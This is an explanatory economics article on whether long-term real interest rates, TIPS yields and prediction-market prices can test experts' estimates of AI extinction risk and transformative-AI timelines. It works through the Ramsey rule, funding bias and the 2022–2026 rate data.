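# Interest rates and prediction markets as checks on AI risk estimates

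## Why compare AI risk estimates with market prices?

An AI risk estimate is someone's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very bad outcome, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, executives and forecasters have published widely varying estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, puts it near 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared Hinton's award and now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects these views alongside a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

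Some economists and forecasters want to check AI risk estimates against market prices, mainly long-term interest rates and the odds on prediction markets, because traders lose money when they are wrong, while experts often lose nothing.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI need an outside check because nobody can test them against past outcomes. We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. That test doesn't work for extinction, which happens at most once and would leave nobody to check the forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who proposed the interest-rate check, had the same problem when they looked for historical evidence, because no authoritative measure exists of how existential risk has changed over time. A researcher's 10% might be ten times too high or five times too low, and nobody can measure the error directly because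 the true figure is unknown.

Critics therefore argue about motives, and they can cite many funding ties. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes the response of the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that people warning of extinction had amplified Coxon's thread in its first minutes, and that their funding networks overlapped with those of the AI companies. Thayer named Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helps to finance. Thayer spoke of a PR operation, but even without one, researchers whose grants exist because AI looks dangerous may lose them by finding that it isn't. Even people who want more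 of this funding share some of this concern. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that philanthropists fund a body to watch for signs that humans are losing control of AI, but warns that the AI safety donors are "not ideologically neutral" and could shape how the body frames its findings.

Company money may bias estimates in the opposite direction. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies control the data outsiders need to study their products and pay for much of the research. Three of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. Departing employees can also face personal pressure. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, a refusal that Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Anyone who does sign has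 a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to the evidence.

Safety grants don't always push risk estimates up, nor does company pay always push them down. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund safety grants, are also investors in Anthropic, and many critics think AI companies profit from alarm because frightening products sound powerful and heavy regulation would shut out smaller rivals. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the remedies proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "relatively toothless". Alexander thinks the claims of a corporate plot are plainly false. Most of the surveyed researchers were academics with no company affiliation, and Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that nobody invented the worry to sell a product, but weaker evidence about whether the worried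 academics, who have incentives of their own, are right.

### Hanson's proposal

Robin Hanson criticized those academic incentives in his essay *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), later published in the journal *Social Epistemology* (1995). He argued that academics win publications, grants and tenure by telling a good story to other insiders, whether or not the story later proves true. He wanted them to bet in a market he called "idea futures", where anyone could stake money on how a scientific dispute would eventually end, and journalists would report the odds as the current consensus.

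In a prediction market, a bank might sell a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank always pays out exactly what it took in. People then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the traders' rough consensus is a 32% chance of rain. Coupons can also be tied to a scientific theory, with a panel of judges deciding, perhaps decades later, whether it was right. Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist whose contemporaries dismissed his theory of continental drift as impossible. Wegener could have offered a bet at odds of one to four, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged.

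In one of Hanson's invented stories, a food company wants to bury a finding that peanut butter is deadly. Its usual method is to pay for rival studies until the public gives up. With a betting market, it would have to keep buying losing bets, with no obvious limit on the bill, while its own employees quietly bet against it. Speculators would consult research insiders, who tend to know which laboratories find whatever their funders want. This is more or less the whole case for checking funded research against a market price, and it assumes that the speculators eventually get paid.

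Prediction markets have some support on questions that a new experiment can settle. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that one did very well at picking which of 21 published social-science studies would hold up when other scientists repeated them. Hanson himself saw problems with other kinds of question. He thought few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilization, partly because they wouldn't trust the bank to outlast the bet. He also thought few would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. These two cases closely resemble the outcomes at issue with *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or that causes human extinction.

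### Bonds, contracts and forecasts

The argument uses two kinds of price, and the older is the price of a bond. A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The borrower, a government or company, promises fixed payments until a set date. The *yield* is the yearly return the bond gives a buyer at today's price. If a bond promises a single payment of $100 in one year, a buyer who pays $95 earns about 5.3%, and a buyer who pays $98 earns about 2%. Because the payment is fixed, a higher price means a lower yield. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Do Bond Prices and Interest Rates Move in Opposite Directions?* (2023) gives an everyday example, a $1,000 bond that pays $50 a year. Once new bonds pay only 4.5%, the owner of the old one can sell it for more than $1,000.

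Lenders care about what their money will buy. The *real interest rate*, written *r*, is the yearly return on a loan after subtracting inflation, so a loan at 5% during 3% inflation has an *r* of about 2%. For most bonds, *r* is hard to measure because it depends on future inflation, which has to be estimated. The US government sells bonds that avoid this problem, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or *TIPS*. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that the sum owed to the investor rises and falls with consumer prices, and the government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted sum. If prices rise 3%, the sum owed on a $1,000 TIPS becomes $1,030, and a 2% rate then pays $20.60 a year instead of $20. The yield on TIPS is therefore a direct measure of *r*, though Chow and colleagues caution that it also reflects risk and how easily investors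 can resell the bonds. TIPS run for 5, 10 or 30 years, and their yield can fall below zero. Analysts quote small changes in yield in *basis points*, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

Chow and colleagues use a textbook formula called the Ramsey rule to infer beliefs about AI from interest rates, because bond yields don't directly measure probabilities. Under this rule, people save less if they expect to become very rich or die soon, which raises interest rates.

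Prediction markets are a more direct check than interest rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) defines them as exchanges for contracts that pay out according to whether a specific event happens. Buyers and sellers set the price between them, whereas a traditional bookmaker sets the odds. Each contract usually trades between one cent and one dollar and pays a dollar if the event occurs, so people read a price of 65 cents as a 65% chance (Demand Progress, 2026). Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes a contract on more than eight inches of snow in New York, bought for 75 cents. The buyer gains 25 cents if the snow comes and loses 75 cents if it doesn't, and so breaks even on average when the chance is 75%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

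The usual argument for trusting such prices follows from this. Astral Codex Ten's *prediction market faq* argues that if a market did consistently worse than the best available expert, a trader could get rich by always betting on the expert's opinion, and those bets would move the price towards it. This requires a long run of questions that get settled, with enough money on each to make the effort worthwhile. But sport accounted for roughly 87% of the $39.7 billion traded on Kalshi, one of the two dominant exchanges, in the year to February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

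Like a prediction market, a *forecasting platform* displays a percentage that moves with the news. But Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. Its users enter probabilities, stake no money, and receive scores that reward them for reporting what they truly believe. Leaderboards and tournament prizes also motivate them. The site then combines everyone's forecasts into one number. Chow and colleagues argue that the logic of efficient markets doesn't apply, because a user who spots a mistake in that number can't make a fortune by correcting it. The number is not necessarily less accurate as a result, and Metaculus reports that it beat real-money markets on the 2022 US midterm elections.

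### What a gap is made of

Suppose, then, that a researcher's estimate and a market price differ. Call the difference the *benchmark gap*, and call anyone whose pay or grants come from a body with a stake in how large AI risk appears a *funded researcher*. The gap has four parts:

**benchmark gap = difference in the question + difference in information + pricing distortion + funding bias**

Suppose a funded researcher says there is a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people by 2050. Meanwhile, a contract that pays a dollar if a United Nations inquiry blames AI for a million deaths before 2040 trades at 3 cents. Read as a probability, that price is 7 percentage points below the researcher's estimate.

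The gap between the researcher's 10 and the market's 3 has four parts. The funding bias is the difference between her actual estimate and the one she would have given if nobody with a stake had ever paid her. The difference in the question is how much that second estimate would change if she were asked about the exact event in the contract, with its earlier deadline and its inquiry. The difference in information, which here includes reasoning as well as facts, is the change from that answer to the traders' judgement of the same event. The pricing distortion is the change from the traders' beliefs to the price at which they actually trade. The parts add up to 7 by definition, and any of them can be negative.

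| Points | Funding has no effect | Funding explains the gap | Funding lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the question | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Difference in information | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Pricing distortion | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Funding bias | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| **Benchmark gap** | **7** | **7** | **7** |

An outsider sees only the bottom row, which is the same in every column. In the right-hand column, the researcher has understated her estimate by 3 points, perhaps to please an employer that sells AI, and she still looks alarmist compared with the market.

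Estimating funding bias requires limits on the other terms. Suppose that, of a 7-point gap, the question accounts for 2 to 5 points, information for −1 to 3, and pricing for 0 to 2. Together they explain between 1 and 10 points, which leaves a funding bias of −3 to 6 points, so there may be none at all. If better evidence capped the three terms at 3, 1 and 1, they could explain at most 5 points, and funding bias would have to account for at least 2.

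Asking the researcher about the contract's exact wording ensures that the estimate and the price answer the same question. Differences in information are harder to remove, partly because it isn't obvious which side has more. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected to science betting on the ground that few traders will have run an experiment, so most of them contribute opinion. An AI specialist may know things the traders don't, in which case a market full of specialists would shrink the gap between the estimate and the price even if nobody's funding changed.

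Market prices can overstate or understate what traders believe about the risk. A trader who thinks the 3-cent contract is worthless has to put up 97 cents until 2040 to win 3 cents, a total return of about 3% over fourteen years. Hardly anyone will bother, so the price can stay well above what traders think the contract is worth. Hanson's bank would have reduced this problem by paying interest on the stakes. But a trader who expects a catastrophe may bid too little because she doubts she will be around to collect.

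Another limitation of the identity is that it doesn't count a funder's choice of whom to hire as funding bias. If a funder hires only people who were already worried, each of them would give the same number unpaid, so the selection appears as a difference in information. Amodei's record from 2013 shows that he didn't make up his fears for money, but it doesn't explain how he and people like him came to control the budgets.

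### Being paid for accuracy and having no stake

Having an *incentive to be accurate* is different from being *neutral*, but people who recommend market checks often confuse the two when they describe traders as disinterested. A person has an incentive to be accurate if she does better when her forecast turns out right. She is neutral if she has no stake in which answer is right, or in which answer other people believe. A tenured academic with no AI grants and no AI shares may be neutral and still lose nothing by guessing carelessly. A trader loses money on careless guesses, but she may also own half a million dollars of chipmaker stock, which gives her a stake in the answer.

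Insider trading shows that traders can have an incentive to be accurate without being neutral. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes allegations that public and private employees with confidential information placed suspiciously well-timed trades. In April 2026, the Senate barred its members and staff from prediction markets. An official who bets on a decision she is about to make has a strong incentive to be accurate, but she is far from neutral. Her trades may make the price a better forecast, which is why some people oppose restrictions on insiders.

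Hanson proposed letting anyone trade, whatever their interests, and having neutral people settle the bets, such as random juries who "have never had a stake in the question". He also admitted that traders' existing stakes affect their bets. For example, an investor with most of her savings in AI companies might pay 3 cents for a catastrophe contract she thinks is worth 2, because it would pay out just as her shares collapsed. Hanson expected such distortions to be minor unless people's beliefs correlated with their outside stakes and those stakes made up nearly all their wealth. Both conditions could easily hold for a long-serving employee of an AI company, who may own shares worth millions.

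## Why should interest rates rise if people expect riches or extinction?

Chow and colleagues published the interest-rate argument as an online post in January 2023, turned it into a paper that November, and were still revising it in June 2026. The argument begins with every saver's choice between spending a dollar now and lending it to spend the proceeds later.

Suppose a woman expects AI to make her ten times richer within a few years. An extra dollar will mean little to her by then, so she would rather spend it today, and she may also borrow against her future income. If she instead expects AI to kill everyone, she would also rather spend the dollar today, because savings will be useless afterwards. If enough people think like her, fewer will lend and more will want to borrow, so borrowers will have to offer a higher *r*. Halperin, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic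 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), compares this to a shortage of apples raising their price.

Economists call the preference for steady consumption over time *consumption smoothing*. People have this preference because *marginal utility*, the value of one more unit of consumption, falls as they get richer. Someone who expects to be much richer later therefore gains by shifting some spending to the present, and someone who expects to be dead gains even more.

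Halperin also points to companies' demand for loans. Meta recently sold about $27 billion of bonds, and other AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which also pushes interest rates up. But companies borrow because they expect AI to be profitable. Only the saver's reasoning also applies to extinction, so the check on AI risk estimates depends on that reasoning.

### The Ramsey rule

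The Ramsey rule turns the saver's reasoning into a formula:

**r = ρ + δ + γg**

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra yearly return people want just for waiting. δ (delta) is the chance each year that humanity goes extinct, and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. γ (gamma) measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer, and so how much they dislike uneven consumption. When a person becomes twice as rich, she values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Chow and colleagues count extinction risk as part of impatience, but separating the two makes the argument easier to follow.

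Suppose the woman is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. If her ρ is 1% and nothing else matters, she wants $101 back. If she also expects to be 30% richer next year and her γ is 1, each dollar will be worth only 77% as much to her then as it is now. She therefore needs $130 back, or about $131 including her impatience.

Chow and colleagues use a more extreme example for extinction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year, and otherwise everyone's income stays the same. A person who borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to collect. She stops wanting to borrow more only when the loan costs $20 to repay, which is an interest rate of 100%. (The Ramsey rule would give 50% here. It's an approximation that works well when the yearly risk is small.)

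For AI-driven growth, they set γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, and leave out extinction. If consumption grows by 2% a year, *r* is 1% + 2% = 3%. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, *r* becomes 31%. The 30% figure is the researcher Tom Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". In Chow and colleagues' data, real interest rates had never gone above 5%.

γ is the least certain number in this calculation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, and their own regressions suggest a value near the bottom of that range. With growth of 30%, *r* is 16% if γ is 0.5 and 151% if γ is 5. Even 16% would be far outside anything in their data, so the choice of γ matters little when growth is this fast and everyone is sure it's coming.

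Halperin calls the argument a "simple gut check" on forecasts of 10% or 30% growth, but says that growth of 5% would be hard to detect. With γ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% adds 3 percentage points to *r*. Long-term rates have already risen by roughly that much since the depths of the pandemic, and he thinks this was probably because of the fight against inflation.

### The Euler equation and uncertainty

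The Ramsey rule treats future growth as known. It is a special case of the *Euler equation*, which also covers uncertain growth and describes a saver who can't do better by moving a dollar from one year to the next:

**u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × (1 − δ)/(1 + ρ) × E[u′(C₁)]**

C₀ and C₁ are her consumption this year and next year. u′ is marginal utility, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen if humanity survives. The left side is what she loses by saving one dollar, and the right side is what she expects to gain. She gets back 1 + *r* dollars, which she discounts for the wait and for the chance that nobody survives, and then values at next year's marginal utility. If the right side were smaller, she would save less, and if everyone did the same, *r* would have to rise until the two sides matched.

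If marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power −γ, and growth is certain, the equation becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ/(1 − δ). Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition, and for small values the result is very close to the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + δ + γg.

If growth is uncertain, bad outcomes count for more than good ones, because an extra dollar is worth most to people when they are poor. Suppose AI has an even chance of raising everyone's consumption by 30% next year or cutting it by 15%. Average growth is 7.5%, which would add 7.5 percentage points to *r* with γ at 1 if it were certain. The gamble adds only 2.8 points, because the possible 15% fall gives people a reason to save. With γ at 2, the gamble adds 1.2 points, whereas certain growth of 7.5% would add more than 15.

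Chow and colleagues give a general formula for this effect, which holds when growth follows a standard bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

**r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V**

*V* is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely growth might differ from its average. The last term hardly matters in ordinary times. If growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points in a year and γ is 1, uncertainty lowers *r* by only 0.02 percentage points.

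Uncertainty matters more when a good or bad outcome would last. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) model an economy in which people don't know what long-run growth will be after AI. The deduction in their model increases with the length of the loan, because an error in the growth rate compounds every year. The same 2-point uncertainty lowers a 30-year rate by about 0.6 points if it applies to growth over all of the next thirty years. News about AI could therefore raise expected growth without changing interest rates if it also made people much less sure what to expect.

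### Turning a probability into an interest rate

An investor who takes AI seriously usually has a probability in mind, such as a 20% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. Chow and colleagues put such probabilities into a year-by-year model. A much shorter calculation, which isn't theirs, gives similar answers and shows more clearly where they come from.

Suppose a bond makes one inflation-adjusted payment in *T* years, and transformative AI has probability *q* of arriving before then. If it arrives, the payment is worth *m* times what it would otherwise be worth to the investor. An *m* of 1 means AI makes no difference to the payment's value, while an *m* of 0 means the payment is worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they could want.

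Call the price of the bond without AI P₀. With AI, there is a 1 − q chance that the payment keeps its full value and a *q* chance that it keeps only the fraction *m*. The price is therefore P₀ × (1 − q + qm). A lower price means a higher yield, and spreading the difference over *T* years gives:

**change in r = −ln(1 − q + qm)/T**

"ln" is the natural logarithm, which appears because interest compounds. If *q* is 20% and *m* is 0, the price falls by a fifth, which raises the yearly return over thirty years by 0.74 percentage points.

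| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays (q) | 30-year rate, m = 0 | 30-year rate, m = 0.5 | 10-year rate, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.03 points | +0.02 points | +0.10 points |
| 10% | +0.35 points | +0.17 points | +1.05 points |
| 20% | +0.74 points | +0.35 points | +2.23 points |
| 50% | +2.31 points | +0.96 points | +6.93 points |

The formula holds only if investors hold the belief *q* and trade on it. The prospect of AI must also leave P₀ unchanged, which means that people's impatience, their spending today and their expectations for a world without transformative AI all stay the same. Finally, a single value of *m* must represent every way that AI might turn out.

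Extinction makes *m* exactly 0, and rapid growth soon brings it close to 0. If γ is 1 and AI raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, a bond payment that arrives one year after growth speeds up is still worth 78% of its normal value. After ten years it's worth about 9%, and after twenty years less than 1%. Zero is therefore a reasonable approximation for the growth case too, unless AI arrives shortly before the bond pays out.

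Growth reduces *m* only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable, which it may not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't one thing. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as a drug that stops ageing, a dollar might be worth as much to someone in 2050, when she is rich, as it is to her today. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add another for people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Growth that makes everyone richer together wouldn't change how much those people value a dollar. In both cases *m* stays near 1 for growth but is still 0 for extinction. In some other models, such as the one in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), *m* exceeds 1, so the prospect of AI lowers interest rates.

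### The exercise with Cotra's forecast

Chow and colleagues tested their model on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when computers would have enough power to match a human brain. In their smoothed version of her 2022 numbers, the chance that transformative AI arrives is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI, once it arrives, kills everyone, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. In the other 85%, growth jumps to 30% a year, and if transformative AI never arrives, growth stays at 1.8%.

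Without any prospect of transformative AI, their model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate rises to 5.9%. The actual US rate was 1.6% when they wrote. When they added a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, which gives people a reason to save, Cotra's probabilities still raised the rate by 2.1 points.

The short formula comes close to these results. Cotra's yearly chances give a *q* of about 63% over thirty years. With *m* at 0, that raises the rate by about 3.4 points, for a total of 6.3% with yearly compounding. Chow and colleagues get the same 6.3% when they assume transformative AI always causes extinction. When they assume it never does, they get 5.8%, which corresponds to an *m* just under 0.1. The gap is only half a percentage point, and it exists because in some of the prosperous futures growth has only just taken off when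 the bond pays.

Changing the date of arrival has a much larger effect. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, with the same yearly odds afterwards, raises the 30-year rate in their model by 6.5 percentage points. A 50% chance by 2027 raises it by 13 points. A 10% chance by 2043 raises it by only 0.5 points, and a 20% chance by 2043 raises it by 1.1 points.

### Which estimates an interest rate can check

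Interest rates are good evidence against confident forecasts that transformative AI is close. An investor who sees a 50% chance of it arriving within ten years, with *m* near 0, should want almost 7 percentage points of extra yearly return on a 10-year bond. If nearly everyone with money believed this, the effect on interest rates would be hard to miss. Chow and colleagues therefore concluded in 2023 that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years, and added that anyone who disagreed could bet on rates rising. The same test applies to very high estimates of extinction risk, such as Kokotajlo's 80%. If that means extinction within thirty years, investors who agreed with him would demand an extra 5.4 points a year on a 30-year bond.

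Most of the argument about AI risk concerns smaller probabilities, and interest rates are nearly useless for telling them apart. An extinction risk of 1% over thirty years adds 0.03 percentage points to the rate and a risk of 10% adds 0.35, a difference of about a third of a point. Chow and colleagues' model, with no AI in it, missed the actual 30-year rate by 1.2 points. They call this a known weakness of such a simple model, and they reasonably prefer to look at how much AI changes the predicted rate. But we can observe only the actual rate, and to find out how much of it is due to AI, we have to know what it would have been otherwise.

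Suppose she can estimate the rate without AI to within one point, and the actual rate matches her estimate exactly. AI might still be adding a full point, because her estimate could be a point too high. Over thirty years, one point corresponds to a *q* of 26%, so she can't rule out any risk between zero and about a quarter. The benchmark gap in the earlier example, between a researcher's 10% and a market's 3%, would amount to 0.25 points on a 30-year bond if both numbers referred to extinction. That is well within her margin of error, so she couldn't use the rate to detect a funder's influence.

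Interest rates also can't show whether investors fear AI or are excited about it. In the Ramsey rule, a rise in δ and a rise in γg have the same effect on *r*. In Andrews and Farboodi's more formal model, asset holdings stop mattering to anyone after a certain date, and bond prices are the same whether that date brings a disaster or unlimited consumption. If beliefs about AI added 0.74 percentage points to the 30-year rate, investors might be expecting a 20% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of paradise or 10% of each. Looking at a different asset with the same payment date wouldn't help if a payoff of any size is worthless in both futures, because neither future would then contribute to the asset's price.

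A low interest rate can therefore put a ceiling on the extinction risk that investors have in mind, but a high rate isn't enough to establish that they're worried. Even the ceiling has a weakness, because the change in *r* depends on *m* and *q* only through q(1 − m). A 20% chance of an AI that halves the value of the payment has the same effect as a 10% chance of one that makes it worthless. Futures that make bonds *more* valuable, including some very bad ones, would offset the effect of extinction risk. Chow and colleagues note that a disaster that destroys wealth but leaves people alive tends to lower interest rates, because people save to prepare for it. Many AI risk estimates, including those in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. If disempowered people would still need money, the two outcomes could push rates in opposite directions.

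### Why not use share prices?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think it is nearly futile to infer beliefs about AI from share prices, even though investors can buy shares in the companies that make the chips. Their main reason is that extinction and prosperity affect shares differently. A chipmaker could earn enormous profits if AI goes well, but its shares would be worth nothing if everyone died. A high share price might therefore mean that investors see little danger, or that they see a lot of danger but expect profits large enough to outweigh it.

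Prosperity doesn't have a clear effect on share prices either. A share is a claim on future dividends, and investors discount those dividends using an interest rate that rises with growth. In the simplest textbook formula, a share that pays a dividend *D*, growing at the same rate *g* as the economy, has the price P = D/(r − g). Substituting the Ramsey rule for *r* gives:

**P = D/(ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g)**

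If γ is greater than 1, faster growth lowers the share price. With ρ at 3%, γ at 2 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% makes the share worth 20 times its dividend. If growth rises to 5%, the share is worth only 12.5 times its dividend, even though dividends are growing more than twice as fast. With γ at 0.5, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% doubles the price, from 50 times the dividend to 100. Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1. (Chow and colleagues reverse this condition in both the post and the paper, but the paper's own example, equivalent to a γ of 10, is consistent with the calculations here.) Extinction risk lowers the share price whatever γ is.

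Investors also have to guess who will collect the profits. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and they thought a government might well seize any company that built transformative AI. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so a stock index could have left out the most important company. The prices of land and raw materials are also hard to predict. These assets might become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but can't make more land, but higher interest rates would reduce their price and extinction would make them worthless. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly predicts that interest rates would be high whether AI turned out well or badly, but that assets AI could replace would lose value while assets that complement it would gain.

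Matthew Barnett, who had earlier suggested watching chipmakers' shares, replied that this case against shares was overstated. He pointed out that the big chipmakers are mostly public companies and hard for a private rival to displace. He thought the useful signal was the price of their shares relative to other shares, and said Nvidia's had risen by about 161% in the year or so since his suggestion. Comparing shares with one another solves part of the interest-rate problem, because a higher discount rate lowers all their prices, though not always equally. But a rise in Nvidia's price relative to the market shows only that investors expect it to sell a lot of chips, which they could expect without believing in 30% growth. And because extinction would wipe out every company, the risk of it would have little effect on Nvidia's relative price.

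## What do long-term interest rates say, and how well do they track growth and danger?

At the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. In his Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026, Halperin said it was 2.75% that morning. The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) gives 2.96% for 4 August 2026. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an auction later that month produced the highest yield since the Treasury resumed selling 30-year TIPS in 2010.

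Halperin called 2.75% the highest rate in 20 or 25 years, but not an abnormal one. The Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a yield of 3.465% in October 2001, when very few investors can have been thinking about transformative AI. He concludes that investors don't expect growth of 30% in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. Today's rates would be compatible with a boom like that of the late 1990s, in which AI companies make a lot of money, and he thinks a much larger acceleration is quite possible later if machines can do nearly all human work. He acknowledges that people in San Francisco are betting tens of billions of dollars and their careers that this will happen soon.

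### How much of the rise could be due to AI?

Suppose AI explains the whole rise since the end of 2022. Solving the earlier formula for *q*, with *m* at 0, turns the rise into a probability:

**q = 1 − e^(−T × rise in r)**

For Halperin's figure, the rise is 1.15 percentage points. Over thirty years that comes to 0.345, and e^(−0.345) is 0.71, so *q* is 29%.

| Bond and date | Real rate | Rise since the end of 2022 | Added chance of transformative AI before the bond pays |
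|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year, 31 March 2026 | 2.75% | 1.15 points | 29% |
| 30-year, 4 August 2026 | 2.96% | 1.36 points | 34% |
| 10-year, 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 0.80 points | 8% |

If the 30-year rate reached 3.3%, the added chance would be 40%. These figures also assume that investors gave AI no chance in 2022. If they already saw a 10% chance, a rise of 1.15 points would imply a 36% chance.

Chow and colleagues' more detailed model gives much the same result. In that model, a 20% chance by 2043 added 1.1 points. At the yearly odds they assume, that equals about a 30% chance over the full thirty years.

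The 10-year bond supports Halperin on timing. Even if AI explains the entire rise in its yield, investors have added only an 8% chance of transformative AI within a decade, unless something else was holding the rate down. But the rise in the 30-year rate could reflect an added 29% or 34% chance over thirty years, so nobody can use that rate to show that a researcher's 10% estimate is too high.

AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because long-term rates have recently moved further than this for other reasons. *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a monthly series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, rose from an average of −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.71% in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) attributes the 2022 surge to high inflation, Russia's war in Ukraine and tighter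 monetary policy. If we measured the rise from November 2021 and attributed all of it to AI, the formula would give a 64% chance of transformative AI, so the estimate depends more on the starting date than on what investors believe about AI.

Inflation is also a plausible cause of the more recent rise. Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock, and CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* reports that investors worried the Federal Reserve would have to raise interest rates. DoubleLine's *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) quotes Fed chairman Kevin Warsh as saying on 29 July that real yields had become "materially higher" in the 42 days since the Fed's last meeting.

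Monetary policy should affect short loans more than long ones, because prices and wages eventually adjust to whatever a central bank does. The surge of 2022 fits that pattern. Between March and December, the 10-year real rate rose from below −1% to 1.6%, while the 30-year rate rose from just below zero to the same level. Since then the 10-year rate has risen to 2.40% and the 30-year rate to 2.96%, which implies that lenders want about 3.2% a year for the second and third decades, twice what they wanted at the end of 2022. Monetary policy doesn't easily explain this. A growing belief that AI will transform the economy in the late 2030s or 2040s would explain it, but lenders might also want extra return on long loans because inflation and interest rates have become harder to predict.

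Government deficits could also raise long-term rates more than short-term ones. US government debt is near 120% of GDP, and if lenders expect decades of heavy borrowing, they can demand higher rates on long-term loans. Companies building data centres compete for the same savings. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and expect it to reach about $755 billion in 2026, equal to 2.4% of US GDP.

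Economists can't isolate AI's effect by estimating each of these effects and subtracting them, because AI influences some of them. Subtracting the effect of borrowing for data centres removes part of AI's effect, while leaving it in mixes executives' hopes for profit with savers' expectations of getting rich or dying. If the building boom adds to inflation, the Fed may raise rates in response, so some of what looks like the effect of monetary policy would be due to AI. Faster growth from AI would also make the government's debt easier to carry.

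### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The method assumes that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with the growth that followed, using data from the US since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. Growth was usually faster in the decade after real rates were high. On their best-fit line, the US 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's −0.2% corresponds to 0.7%. The US rate of 2.40% in August 2026 would correspond to about 3.4%.

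They warn that these predictions take the data "far too seriously". The four economies tend to grow and slow together, and the ten-year periods overlap so much that the US record up to 2022 contains barely two separate decades. Ageing populations may also have lowered both growth and interest rates in these countries, which would make the two seem connected even if neither affected the other. A larger comparison of interest rates and growth, neither adjusted for inflation, in 39 countries since 1954 also shows a positive relationship, but high inflation raises both.

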